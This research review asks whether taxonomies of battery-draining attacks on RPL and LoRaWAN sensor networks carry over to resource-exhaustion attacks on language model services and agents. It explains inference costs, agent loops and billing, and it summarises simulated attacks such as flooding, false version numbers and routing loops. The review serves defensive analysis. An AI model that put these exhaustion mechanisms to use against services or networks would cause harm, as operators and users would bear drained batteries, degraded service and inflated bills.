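# Does the taxonomy of battery-draining attacks on IoT networks transfer to language models and agents?

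## What do a sensor network and a language model service each spend when they work?

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a computer system use up something it needs to keep working: energy, time, memory, computing capacity or money. The attacker does not have to steal data or take control of anything. In the Internet of Things (IoT), the general name for sensors, meters and other devices that communicate over networks, the scarce resource is often a battery. Researchers have studied attacks that drain it, called energy-exhaustion or energy depletion attacks, for about two decades. Newer research, most of it written since 2021, describes inputs and tools that make language models do far more work than a task needs. Whether defenders can reuse the IoT classification for language models depends on how each system uses resources in ordinary work.

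### A battery and a radio

A typical sensor node is a very small computer with little memory, a short-range radio and a pair of AA batteries. Many nodes are deployed where nobody can easily reach them to change the batteries. The radio uses most of the power. The Tmote Sky, a node common in research, draws about 65 milliwatts while its radio receives, 55 while it transmits and 0.11 while it sleeps. A radio listening to a silent channel draws as much power as one receiving a message, so the main way to save energy is to switch the radio off.

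A node's lifetime is the energy in its battery divided by its average power:

lifetime = *C* / (*s* · *P*<sub>sleep</sub> + (1 − *s*) · *P*<sub>active</sub>)

Here *C* is the stored energy and *s* is the share of time the node spends asleep. Two 3,000 mAh cells would power a Tmote Sky for about 3,300 days if it never woke, and 5.8 days if it never slept. By the formula, they would last roughly 490 days with the radio on 1% of the time and roughly 270 days with it on 2%. That increase, about an extra quarter of an hour of listening per day, shortens the node's life by nearly half.

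### How RPL builds and repairs its graph

Most nodes are too far from the gateway to reach it directly, so they relay each other's messages. Engineers call such a network a low-power and lossy network (LLN), because its nodes have little energy and its radio links often fail. The standard routing protocol for LLNs is RPL. Winter, Thubert and colleagues specified it in *RPL* (2012) for networks of a few dozen to thousands of routers. *A Comprehensive Survey on RPL Routing-based Attacks, Defences and Future Directions* (2025) lists smart homes, agriculture and healthcare among RPL's uses.

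RPL arranges the nodes in a destination-oriented directed acyclic graph (DODAG), in which every path leads, without cycles, to a single root, usually the gateway. Each node picks one or more parents closer to the root and sends its data through them. Its position is a number called the rank, which grows with every step away from the root. Rank is not quite a distance, because the rule that computes it, called the objective function, may take account of link quality, delay or energy. Routing depends on the order of the ranks. A node must advertise a higher rank than any of its parents, so a packet that always moves to a lower rank cannot travel in a circle.

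Nodes build this graph with three kinds of control message:

- A DIO (DODAG Information Object) announces the graph to every neighbour in radio range and carries the sender's rank. A node that receives one can choose the sender as a parent, compute its own rank and start sending DIOs itself, so the graph grows outwards from the root.
- A DIS (DODAG Information Solicitation) asks for a DIO. A new node can use it instead of waiting.
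- A DAO (Destination Advertisement Object) travels up the graph and tells the nodes above how to reach the sender. In what RPL calls storing mode, routers along the way keep this information in tables; in non-storing mode only the root keeps it, and writes the whole route into each downward packet.

Links break, so the graph needs repair. In a local repair, a node that has lost its parents looks for a new one. It may first advertise an infinite rank so that the nodes below stop routing through it. In a global repair, the root increases a version number that every DIO carries, and all nodes then choose new positions without being bound by their old ranks. Only the root may increase the version number; the other nodes copy it unchanged. Within one version, a node may not raise its rank more than a set amount above the lowest rank it has advertised. Winter and colleagues explain that without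 this limit, nodes could keep moving deeper in response to one another and waste resources.

RPL lets its graph fall out of date at times, because many link failures are brief and harmless when no data is waiting, and tracking them all would waste energy. Data packets carry the rank of the node that sent them. If a packet marked as going up arrives from a node closer to the root than the receiver, its direction is inconsistent with the nodes' positions. The receiver then starts a local repair, so ordinary data can set off control traffic.

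The trickle timer controls how often nodes send DIOs. *The Trickle Algorithm* (Levis, Clausen and colleagues, 2011) standardised it a year before RPL. Each node divides time into intervals and sends its message at a random moment in the second half of each interval, unless it has already received a set number of consistent messages from neighbours. Each interval is twice as long as the last, up to a maximum, until the node receives an inconsistent message, which resets the interval to the minimum.

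In an example from Levis and colleagues, the timer's shortest interval is 100 milliseconds and can double 16 times, so the longest is about 109 minutes. A node in a stable network then sends at most about 13 messages a day. After a reset, the timer takes about 109 minutes to return to its longest interval, and in that time the node may send 16 messages instead of one. Its neighbours also spend energy receiving them.

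RPL's standard requires a node to reset its timer after certain events, including a contradiction in the rank of a forwarded packet, a DIS sent to all of a node's neighbours (unless a flag in the message restricts this), and joining a new version of the graph. All of these can begin with a message from another node. RPL can use keys to authenticate control messages, but its unsecured mode depends on whatever protection the radio layer provides. The timer saves energy only while the nodes agree, so a false sign of disagreement makes honest nodes spend energy transmitting.

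### What a language model does with a request

A language model service runs in a data centre on mains-powered accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips). It measures its work in tokens, the short words or parts of longer words that the model reads and writes.

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes all the prompt's tokens together. During decode it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another full run of the model. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, explain that prefill is limited by arithmetic speed and decode by the speed of moving data from memory. When the chip decodes a single request, it reloads the model's weights for each token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language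 Models*, 2026).

Prices differ in the same direction. *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) gives OpenAI's standard rates for GPT-5.4 as $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Customers have much more control over the number of input tokens than the number of output tokens. OpenAI tells them that the size of an input does not predict how many tokens the model will generate.

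Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, which they use to work towards an answer before or between its visible parts. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's API does not show these tokens, but they take up space in the context window and are billed. In an example from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens, so the user sees about one eleventh of the billed output.

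To avoid recomputing the whole text for each new token, the server keeps intermediate results for every token so far in the accelerator's memory. This store is the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result). Each request has its own, and the model rereads it at every step. In Ramani and Tantawi's account, the *k*-th output token after a prompt of *n* tokens takes a time of

β + γ(*n* + *k*)

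where β is the computing time for one token and γ the time to access one token's entry in the cache. Summed over an answer of *m* tokens, this is β*m* + γ*m*(*n* + (*m* + 1)/2). The second term contains the square of *m*, so an answer twice as long takes more than twice as much memory work.

*Stream2LLM* (2026) calculates that the cache for one 32,000-token request takes up about 4 GB on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The caches for four such requests take up about as much memory as the model's weights.

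Servers put idle arithmetic units to use by batching, which means processing many users' requests in the same step. The chip then fetches the weights once for all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to a single warehouse trip for many customers' orders. Batching doesn't save on caches in this way, because each request has its own. *PipeMax* (2026) reports that the caches for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each take up about 133 GB on the model Qwen3-32B. When memory runs short, the server must admit fewer requests or interrupt some that are already running.

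In current systems requests join and leave the batch at every step. Ramani and Tantawi model the length of a step as

*T* = α + *X*δ

where α is a fixed overhead, *X* the number of active requests and δ the average work that each adds. On an H100, a widely used accelerator, the model predicted the average time between tokens with an error of about 5% for one language model and 8% for another. It treats every request as average, so it does not show how much one unusually long request harms its neighbours. The direction is clear enough, though: longer sequences and larger batches make each step slower, and everyone in the batch waits for the step to finish.

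### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file. If it returns a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Some tools are part of the agent's own software, while others belong to a tool server, a separate program that the agent often reaches through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

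The model therefore reads an early tool result again at every later step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, write the total input over *N* calls as

*N* · *P* + (*N*(*N* − 1)/2) · *T*

where *P* is the length of the first prompt and *T* the average length of a tool result. Take a prompt of 5,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens. Twenty calls read 290,000 tokens in all, and forty calls read 980,000. Doubling the number of steps has more than tripled the input, with no attacker anywhere. Zhang and Xia's group call this an ordinary cost of continuity: the agent needs its earlier results in order to go on with the task.

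Two practices reduce the resources a language model service uses. The first is prompt caching. The provider keeps the KV cache of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) timed this with a small model on a laptop graphics card in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*. A prompt of 65,536 tokens took 48.1 seconds to process from the start and 0.21 seconds when it was already in the cache, with a reported 237-fold saving. The times would differ in a data centre, but the saving would come from skipping the same work.

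Bolin notes that with cache hits the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. The bill still has a quadratic term, because the provider charges for cached tokens at every call. At GPT-5.4's rates, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, so that term shrinks to a tenth of its former size. Input for the forty-call example costs $2.45 without caching and about 34 cents if every repeated token comes from the cache.

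The other practice is to send less history with each call. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, and when a conversation approaches a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) compared two designs of an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. On one task, the design that sent its full history each time used 1.25 million tokens, and the design that kept its state between steps used 627,000. The design of the loop can therefore double a harmless agent's consumption, which makes "more than the task needs" hard to measure.

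### Who pays

The owner of a sensor network bears all the consequences of extra work, which are shorter battery life and more trips to replace batteries. Nodes near the root drain faster because they relay the traffic of all the nodes below them. Other nodes cannot transfer energy to them. When one of these relays runs out of energy, the nodes below it have to spend energy finding new parents.

For language models, who bears the burden of extra work depends on the contract. Lu and colleagues distinguish the provider that runs the model, the developer that builds an application on it and the end user, and any of them can bear it.

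| Arrangement | What extra work uses up | Who bears it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company calls a provider's model and pays per token | Money, token by token | The company that deploys the model |
| A company runs an open model on its own or rented accelerators | Accelerator time and memory | The same company, through slower service or more hardware |
| A person uses an application for a flat fee | Tokens or accelerator time behind the application | The company behind it; the user may meet delays or limits |
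| A person runs an agent on their own account with a provider | Money, token by token | The user |
| A model runs on a battery-powered device | Stored energy | The device's owner |

Under per-token billing, the price also depends on the kind of token. OpenAI's price list has separate columns for input, cached input, cache writes, and output. Two attacks that add the same number of tokens can therefore produce quite different bills.

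The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reduced throughput and higher operating costs for the provider, and delays, unstable service and higher charges for the user. In its example, which involved no attack, the Chinese company DeepSeek suffered service disruptions when it launched its reasoning model R1, as heavy traffic coincided with an underestimate of how much computing the model's reasoning would take. A provider that charges per token earns some revenue from the excess use, which has no equivalent in a sensor network.

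A company that runs its own model can add servers when load rises, and software often does this automatically. Ramani and Tantawi built a controller that does this, and when they increased the load fourfold, it missed its response-time targets in only 7 of 127 control cycles. Users of such a service may notice nothing during a surge, while the operator pays for the extra machines.

### What it would mean for a taxonomy to transfer

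Almost any two forms of waste share some vocabulary, so the IoT taxonomy must do more than supply names if it is to help someone defend a language model or an agent. Four tests can distinguish a useful classification from a loose analogy.

The most basic test is whether the causal structure is the same. In an IoT category, the attacker's action triggers a rule that honest components follow, and following it uses up a resource. With the trickle timer, a false sign of disagreement makes honest nodes reset their timers, which leads to radio traffic. A language model counterpart would need a similar chain, in which a component responds correctly to a misleading signal and so generates work. A long output alone would not be enough, because it can have many causes.

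The kind of resource an attack uses up also matters. A battery belongs to one device, and the energy it loses does not come back until somebody recharges or replaces it. An accelerator is free for other work once an attack stops, although the hours already lost are gone. Memory for the KV cache is freed when a request ends. Spending drains a budget much as use drains a battery, but the budget's owner can add money remotely or set a limit in advance.

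A taxonomy should also help predict how severe an attack will be. In a sensor network, the damage depends largely on how long the attack keeps radios awake, how many nodes it reaches and where those nodes are in the network. In a model service, it depends on the length of the output, the number of steps, the price of each kind of token and the other requests in the batch. The taxonomy transfers in this respect if someone who knew only an attack's IoT category could guess better than chance how much harm its counterpart against a model service would do.

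Finally, the defences should carry over. If two attacks work in the same way, blocking the chain at the same point should stop both without disrupting legitimate use too much. Limiting that disruption is hard for agents, because the history that makes a long session expensive is also what the agent needs to finish its task. A category can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, two attacks may share a cause but need different defences because only one victim can refuse to spend more.

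## How does the IoT literature sort attacks that exhaust resources?

Researchers have not agreed on a single taxonomy. Those who study RPL work from roughly the same few dozen attacks but sort them differently. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on RPL Routing-based Attacks, Defences and Future Directions*, earlier authors have sorted attacks by goal, origin (specific to RPL or inherited from older sensor networks), the security property they harm and the control message they abuse. *Assessment of Routing Attacks and Mitigation Techniques with RPL Control Messages* (Bang, Rao and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks by control message. *Toward RPL Attacks and Mitigation Taxonomy* (Albinali and Azzedin) builds another scheme from a review of 175 papers.

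One attack can therefore have several labels. In a version number attack, a malicious node raises the version number, which only the root may do, and the whole network rebuilds its graph. This is an attack on resources when sorted by goal, an RPL-specific attack when sorted by origin, an attack on integrity and availability when sorted by security property, and a DIO attack when sorted by control message. The 2025 survey sorts attacks by what it calls their nature and lists this one under repair. Sorting by control message would help an engineer decide which messages to authenticate, but it is a poor guide to battery drain, because a node that advertises a falsely low rank also abuses the DIO, with much less effect on energy.

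### Resources, topology and traffic

Mayzaud, Badonnel and Chrisment published the most widely used scheme in *A Taxonomy of Attacks in RPL-based Internet of Things* (2016). They sort 16 attacks by their main target: the nodes' resources, the network's topology or its traffic. Verma and Ranga later kept the three categories and extended the list to 22.

Mayzaud and colleagues list five attacks on resources and divide them by which node produces the extra load. In a direct attack the malicious node produces the load itself, and in an indirect attack it makes other nodes produce it. The last three columns of this table give the 2025 RPL survey's assessments.

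| Attack | What happens | Type | Attacker | Property harmed | Energy use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flooding | The attacker sends neighbours large numbers of control messages | Direct | Insider or outsider | Availability | High |
| Routing table overload | The attacker announces false routes until a router's table is full | Direct | Insider | Integrity, availability | Low |
| Increased rank | The attacker advertises a falsely high rank, and neighbours look for other parents | Indirect | Insider | Availability | Medium |
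| DAG inconsistency | False flags in data packets suggest a fault in the graph, and nodes try to repair it | Indirect | Insider | Integrity, availability | High |
| Version number | A false version number makes all nodes rebuild the graph | Indirect | Insider | Integrity, availability | High |

The other two categories contain eleven attacks:

- **Topology, worse routes.** A malicious router can announce false routes (routing table falsification), replay old routing messages or send its traffic through its worst available parent. In a sinkhole attack it advertises an attractive position to draw in its neighbours' traffic. In a wormhole attack, two malicious nodes pass traffic through a private link.
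- **Topology, isolated nodes.** A blackhole node discards every packet it should forward; in the variant called selective forwarding, it discards only some. In a DAO inconsistency attack, a node falsely reports a forwarding error, and its parent gives up a valid route.
- **Traffic, eavesdropping.** Sniffing means capturing packets. Traffic analysis means working out the network's structure from the pattern of messages.
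- **Traffic, misappropriation.** A node can advertise a falsely low rank to attract traffic, or use identities that are not its own.

Mayzaud and colleagues compare the attacks on a common set of properties. They record whether the attacker must already belong to the network or can act from outside, and whether it interferes with the network (active) or only listens (passive). They list prerequisites; for instance, routing table overload works only in storing mode. They also record the resource consumed, the security property harmed (confidentiality, integrity or availability), the known mitigations and the overhead of each. Overhead matters because a defence that uses too much energy drains the battery it is meant to protect.

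Flooding has features of both direct and indirect attacks. When a malicious node floods its neighbours with DIS messages, it sends the requests itself, but honest nodes send the replies, and one request can trigger replies from several of them. Mayzaud's group classifies flooding as direct. Because that label doesn't cover the honest nodes' replies, comparing such an attack with one on another kind of system requires tracing its chain of causes.

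The category gives some idea of how much energy an attack will use. Of the five resource attacks, the 2025 survey rates three high for energy use, one medium and one low. The low one, routing table overload, uses up memory. Ten of the other eleven attacks have clear equivalents in the survey, which rates one high, two medium and seven low. A defender who looked only at the resource category would find three of the 2016 scheme's four high-rated attacks but miss DAO inconsistency, which the scheme files under topology.

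These ratings are rough because they come from separate papers, not from experiments run for the survey. The high rating for energy use in DIO suppression attacks is hard to explain. In this attack, a malicious node repeats consistent messages until its neighbours hold back their own as redundant, so the immediate effect is that honest nodes transmit less.

### A scheme based on the nature of the attack

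*A Comprehensive Survey on RPL Routing-based Attacks, Defences and Future Directions* gives two reasons for abandoning the three categories. Many recent attacks combine methods and hit both topology and resources. Others, such as three attacks that respectively forge, drop and provoke DAO messages, are so similar that they are hard to place.

Their replacement has twelve categories: rank, repair, flooding, storing mode, replay, denial of service, packet dropping, identity, hybrid, cross-layer, eavesdropping and miscellaneous. These mix features of RPL that an attacker exploits (rank, repair and storing mode), things an attacker does (flooding, replay and packet dropping) and a result (denial of service). The survey puts an attack named "Energy Depletion" under denial of service rather than flooding, although malicious nodes in that attack also send large numbers of packets towards their victims.

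Still, some of these categories predict energy use well. The survey rates energy use as high for all four attacks under flooding and denial of service, and low for all six under packet dropping. But the storing mode category includes one attack at each level. The total number of attacks is also uncertain, because the survey counts 37 in one table and 33 in its text, and rates 35 in another table.

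### Do forwarding attacks belong on the list?

Mayzaud and colleagues classify blackhole and selective forwarding attacks as topology attacks because they cut nodes off from the network. A node that discards packets saves the energy of forwarding them, and the relays between it and the root have fewer packets to forward. Batteries drain faster only if the loss triggers extra work, for instance if the sender notices it and retransmits, or if nodes start to repair the graph.

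Research on LoRaWAN, another kind of network, supports this. LoRaWAN is a long-range, low-power system whose devices communicate directly with gateways and don't relay one another's messages. In *Classification and Characterization of LoRaWAN Energy Depletion Attacks*, Proto, Miers and Carvalho (2025) rate the potential of selective forwarding to drain a battery from very low to very high, depending on whether devices expect acknowledgements. If they do, they retransmit packets that a compromised gateway has dropped. Otherwise, they carry on as before.

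The same article's introduction lists the sinkhole attack among those that drain batteries, because sensors must retransmit when acknowledgements do not arrive. Its later analysis rates the attack's potential to drain batteries as very low, because the attack may disconnect devices so completely that even retransmission stops. Both descriptions are plausible, but they assume different behaviour from the device. Forwarding attacks therefore drain batteries only in networks where lost packets cause devices to do more work.

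### From sleep deprivation to denial of sleep

The idea of attacking a battery is older than RPL. In 1999, Stajano and Anderson, in *The Resurrecting Duckling*, described a wireless thermometer that sends its reading to other devices on request. A malicious user could keep asking for the temperature just to run the battery down. They called this the "sleep deprivation torture attack" and thought it much more powerful than exhausting a processor, because once the battery is empty, the attacker can stop and the victim stays disabled.

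The attacker in this example follows the protocol, and each request differs from an honest user's only in its purpose. Stajano and Anderson saw a general conflict between making a public service useful to strangers and protecting it from vandals. Restricting access to known users would defeat the purpose of some services, such as web servers.

Later researchers divided the idea up. Brownfield, Gupta and Davis (2005), in *Wireless Sensor Network Denial of Sleep Attack*, describe a scheme that Martin and colleagues devised for handheld computers. It has three classes, which differ in how the attacker gets the device to work:

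- A service request attack repeats valid requests in order to drain power.
- A benign attack starts a power-hungry operation on the device.
- A malignant attack alters the device's programs so that they use more power than they need.

Stajano and Anderson's thermometer attack falls into the first class. The scheme does not depend on any routing protocol, so it can describe an attack on a single device, which RPL taxonomies are not designed to do.

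Brownfield and colleagues treat denial of sleep as a form of denial of service, the broad class of attacks that make a system unavailable. They study the link layer, the part of the network software that controls when a radio sends and listens. An attacker there can corrupt messages with a brief signal so that the sender has to repeat them, or keep asking a node for permission to transmit so that the node stays awake for a message that may never come. The 2016 RPL taxonomy covers only attacks on routing, so it does not include jamming, which also forces retransmissions. Proto and colleagues rate jamming's potential to drain batteries as very high, so an operator who relied on an RPL taxonomy alone would overlook a serious threat to the same nodes.

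Brownfield's group also describes an attack that denies service without draining batteries. In some protocols, a node that overhears two others reserving the channel goes to sleep until they have finished. An attacker can broadcast false reservations to keep nodes asleep. The sleeping nodes cannot send or receive data, but their batteries may last longer.

### Schemes built around energy

Nguyen, Lin and Hwang (2019), in *Energy Depletion Attacks in Low Power Wireless Networks*, start from the effect and review attacks across many wireless technologies. They define an energy depletion attack as one that exploits flaws in communication protocols to force devices into energy-intensive tasks, such as repeatedly checking worthless messages that turn out to be unauthenticated. They conclude that most existing low-power wireless technologies are vulnerable, so the problem extends well beyond RPL.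 Herrera-Loera, Del-Valle-Soto and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review and Energy-Centric Taxonomy of Jamming Attacks and Countermeasures*, also build their classification around energy, but cover only jamming.

Proto and colleagues classify attacks by aim and separately estimate the energy loss. They collected 31 attacks on LoRaWAN from 18 earlier reviews and sorted them into six categories: denial of service, interception of communications, hijacking of sessions, data corruption, spoofing, and a mixed category for attacks with several aims or none of these. For the 16 attacks in the denial-of-service and mixed categories, they then considered which parts of a device each attack would keep busy.

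The article's scale has five levels, from "very low", a loss of up to 20% of battery life, to "very high", a loss of more than 80%. It is based on an emulated device that transmits once a minute and is idle for about 57 seconds in between. An attack could fill the idle time with transmitting, receiving or computing. The article's figures for electric current imply that filling all of it would shorten battery life by about 98% for transmitting, 89% for receiving and 72% for computing. The article gives 40% for computing, which does not match its inputs. Few real attacks would fill every idle second, and the published descriptions did not show how much activity each attack adds, so the ratings are wide ranges, often from low to very high.

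### When the aim and the effect differ

Eleven of the 16 attacks had some potential to drain batteries. Proto and colleagues point out that draining the battery is often not the main purpose of such attacks. Someone who jams a radio channel may only want to block communication, but the devices waste energy because they keep trying to send their messages.

If energy loss is often a side effect, any taxonomy based on goals will leave many energy-draining attacks out of its energy category. The LoRaWAN study, for example, leaves spoofing attacks out of its energy analysis because they have other objectives. One of them is ACK spoofing, in which a compromised gateway withholds an acknowledgement and, according to the article, the device sends another message. Selective forwarding received an energy rating of up to "very high" because of the same chain of events, but ACK spoofing has no energy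 rating.

An attacker's goal is also hard to observe. An operator can trace which message made a node reset its timer, but cannot tell from the message whether its sender wanted to drain the battery, disrupt the routes or do neither, since a faulty node might send the same message. The 2016 scheme partly avoids this problem, because the operator can often identify an attack's target from its effects without knowing the motive. It still assigns each attack one main target, which is hard to do for hybrid attacks.

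It works better to rate every attack for energy loss, whatever its category. The 2025 RPL survey and the LoRaWAN study both do this in their tables, though the LoRaWAN study covers only the attacks it selected. Each rating has to include the conditions under which it holds, such as whether acknowledgements are on. The 2016 division into direct and indirect attacks is also still useful, despite the trouble with flooding, because it is based on which components produce the load. Investigators can determine that from traffic records without knowing what the attacker wanted.

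## How do flooding and forwarding attacks drain batteries, and by how much?

Published results range from no change in a node's power use to more than ten times the normal level. They vary because of differences in the attacks themselves, as well as in where researchers placed the attacker, how much the nodes slept before the attack and which baseline the researchers used.

### From current to days

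A 2,400 mAh battery that supplies an average of 0.1 mA lasts 24,000 hours, or 1,000 days. If an attack raises the average to 1 mA, the battery lasts 100 days.

A part-time attack does less damage than a constant one because battery life depends on the average current over the whole life of the battery. If the same node draws 1 mA for one hour a day and 0.1 mA for the other 23, it averages about 0.14 mA and lasts about 727 days. One hour of attack per day therefore shortens its life by more than a quarter.

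This arithmetic is optimistic because it treats battery capacity as fixed. *Battery draining attacks against edge computing nodes in IoT networks* (Smith, Palin and colleagues, 2020) puts the capacity of an AA battery between 450 and 2,640 mAh, depending on how fast the device draws on it. A strong attack may therefore shorten a node's life by more than the rise in current alone would.

An attack cannot make a node draw more power than its components draw when all are switched on. A Tmote Sky averages about 0.76 milliwatts with its radio on 1% of the time and about 65 milliwatts if it never sleeps, so keeping its radio awake can multiply its power use by about 86 at most. If the radio was already on half the time, the limit is about two. Some devices sleep far more than this. In a 2024 model, *Energy performance of LR-FHSS* calculates that a LoRaWAN device sending one byte every 500 minutes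 would last about 20 years on a 230 mAh button cell. Such a device draws an average of only 1.3 microamperes, so even a few extra seconds of radio time per day would shorten its battery life substantially.

### False signals that spread

In a solicitation flood, a malicious node sends DIS messages that make its neighbours reset their trickle timers and answer with DIOs, and every radio in range stays on to receive the traffic. *Battery Drain Denial-of-Service Attacks and Defenses in the Internet of Things* (Ioulianou, Vassilakis and Logothetis, 2019) simulated a network of seven Tmote Sky nodes in which one node sent such a flood and also raised the version number. It tested this attack for ten minutes with each of two radio settings.

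With the first setting, nodes switched their radios off between brief checks of the channel and slept most of the time until the attack began. During the attack, their radios were on 50% of the time, up from about 15%. The three nodes closest to the attacker spent the most time receiving.

With the second setting, the radios were on 99.87% of the time even without an attack. Ioulianou and colleagues conclude that the attack drained these nodes too, because they received more messages. That is doubtful, since a Tmote Sky draws as much power listening for messages as receiving them. The flood drains a battery by keeping the radio on when it would otherwise sleep, and these radios almost never slept.

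A false version number travels further than a solicitation because each node that receives it resets its timer and passes the number to its neighbours. Mayzaud, Sehgal and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of RPL DODAG Version Attacks*, simulated this on a grid of 20 nodes. They placed the attacker at each of the 19 positions other than the root and ran the whole set five times.

The network sent about 1,250 control messages in 50 minutes without an attacker and up to 18 times as many with one. The attack also cut the share of data packets that reached the root by up to about 30%. The increase in control messages was generally largest when the attacker was far from the root. Nodes across the whole network sent more messages, and most of the increase came from nodes that were not the attacker's neighbours. *A potential flooding version number attack against RPL based IOT networks* (2022) reports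 a similar increase, 1,426% over the attack-free case, for repeated false version numbers.

Those figures are message counts, and energy use does not rise in proportion to them. Smith and colleagues measured both radio time and power in five-hour simulations of one server, five honest nodes and one malicious node, with the same layout for each attack. False version numbers multiplied the time that honest nodes spent transmitting by about 50 (the article's text and table give slightly different figures), but their average power by 11.5. The last column below applies the measured ratios to the 1,000-day node from the earlier example.

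| Attack | Average power, as a multiple of the attack-free run | Life of a 1,000-day node under constant attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False version numbers | 11.5 | 87 days |
| Packet flooding | 4.9 | 206 days |
| Solicitation flood | 2.7 | 369 days |
| Selective forwarding | About 1 | Little change |
| Decreased rank | About 1 | Little change |

The order of these attacks is more reliable than the size of the ratios. Under the version number attack, the average honest node drew 106 milliwatts. According to the article's list of components, a radio that receives continuously draws about 56 milliwatts, and the processor is unlikely to account for the rest. In another of the article's tests, idle nodes used 11% of a 1,000 mAh battery in an hour, which implies a current of 113 mA, six times what the radio draws. If the simulation overstated every run by the same factor, the ratios are still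 right, but the article doesn't provide a way to check this.

A malicious node can also provoke DAO messages, which carry routes up to the root. Each DIO contains a counter, and when a parent raises its counter, the nodes directly below it must announce their routes again. *The DAO Induction Attack Against the RPL-based Internet of Things* (Shabani Baghani, Rahimpour and Khabbazian, 2020) simulated a node that kept raising its counter for no reason. In non-storing mode, every node that sees the change also raises its own counter, so a single false increment makes all the nodes below the attacker transmit. This cascade does not occur in storing mode. Across networks of 20 to 50 nodes, average power consumption rose in both modes, but more in non-storing mode.

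Shabani Baghani's group placed the attacker next to the root, where it has the most nodes below it. False version numbers, however, produced the most traffic when the attacker was at the opposite end of the network. Which captured node would do the most harm therefore depends on the mechanism the attacker uses.

### Loops that RPL fails to repair

A routing loop wastes energy on the packets that circle in it and on the control messages that nodes send to break it. The first node to find a mismatch between a packet's direction and the nodes' ranks marks the packet and forwards it. If another node finds a mismatch in the marked packet, it drops the packet and resets its trickle timer, which makes it send control messages more often.

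An attacker can fake the mismatch by writing false flags into packets. It can also advertise a false rank, so that honest nodes rearrange themselves into loops and their own packets produce real mismatches. These loops are one possible result of the decreased rank attack, in which a node pretends to be closer to the root than it is. The 2016 taxonomy does not count the decreased rank attack as an attack on resources, and it was usually expected to do little harm unless the attacker also dropped packets.

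Ghaleb, Al-Dubai and colleagues tested that expectation in *Resolving the Decreased Rank Attack in RPL's IoT Networks* (2023), using 51 simulated nodes that each sent one packet a minute. When the attacker was one hop from the root, some nodes chose it as their parent, but power use did not rise. At two hops, the attack succeeded fully, but power use still did not rise. At three hops, average power use rose steadily once the attack began, with either of RPL's two standard objective functions.

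The difference depends on which nodes receive the attacker's packets. When the attacker is one or two hops from the root, the root is the first node that could find a mismatch, and it accepts the packet. When the attacker is three hops away, there are ordinary nodes in between. RPL's local repair never broke loops quickly, although Ghaleb and colleagues had expected it to. Nodes near the attacker kept changing parents, announcing an infinite rank and rejoining the graph, and each round reset their timers.

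They then measured individual nodes in a network of 11. With one of the standard objective functions, the three nodes in the attacker's range drew 3.0 to 4.2 times as much power as they did with the group's own objective function, which blocked the attack. Three other nodes drew 1.6 to 2.2 times as much, and the last three drew about the same. On average, the nine nodes drew 2.2 times as much. An operator who looked only at that average would expect the batteries to last a little under half as long as usual, but the worst-hit node would run out in about a quarter of its usual time.

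This may explain why Smith and colleagues found no effect from the same attack. In their small network, four of the five honest nodes reached the server through the malicious node and the fifth reached it directly, so the attacker was probably next to the server, one of the positions where Ghaleb's group saw no rise. Smith and colleagues' selective forwarding attack also left power use unchanged, which fits the earlier point that lost packets drain batteries only if some device responds to the loss.

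Mayzaud, Sehgal and colleagues found that the version of RPL in Contiki, the operating system they used, did not mark or drop looping packets and did not reset timers as it should. They added the missing functions before testing. A network with the unmodified software might use less energy under attack, because its nodes would not attempt the repair that the standard requires.

### Traffic that other nodes must relay

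The attacks above make honest nodes produce their own messages. An attacker can also send ordinary data for other nodes to forward. When one RPL node sends a packet to another, the packet usually travels up to an ancestor they share, or to the root in non-storing mode, and then back down. Each node along the way has to receive and retransmit it.

Pu and Groves (2019), in *Energy Depletion Attack in Low Power and Lossy Networks*, simulated this with 100 nodes in a 200-by-200-metre area. Honest nodes sent a packet every ten seconds on average, and malicious nodes sent packets at 1.25 to about 6 times that rate. Without an attack, energy consumption over the 5,000-second simulation was about 0.5 joules. Energy consumption rose with the attack rate, and it rose linearly as the number of malicious nodes increased from one to five, but the article shows the amounts only in graphs.

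Energy use should increase linearly with the number of attack packets, because honest nodes generate nothing new and each attack packet uses a fixed amount of energy that depends on the length of its path. In contrast, a single message with a false version number can trigger activity across the whole network. But the DIO traffic from each node has an upper limit, because a trickle timer can't go below its shortest interval however many false signals arrive.

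Pu and Groves calculated energy use from the packets that nodes forwarded or overheard. This leaves out the energy a radio uses listening when no packets arrive, which accounts for much of a real node's consumption. Including it would raise normal consumption and make the attack look smaller by comparison.

An attacker who can choose a packet's route can make the network use more energy to deliver it. Vasserman and Hopper (2013) studied this in *Vampire attacks*, for networks that use source routing, in which the sender writes the whole route into the packet. In their carousel attack, the route contains loops, so the same nodes forward a packet several times. In their stretch attack, the route makes a long detour through nodes that would not otherwise have handled the packet.

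They simulated 30 nodes with one attacker in a random position, and compared the energy for one message with the energy for the same message on an honest route:

| Attack | Average increase | Standard deviation | Largest increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looped route | 1.48 times | 0.99 | 3.96 times |
| Stretched route | 2.67 times | 2.49 | 10.5 times |

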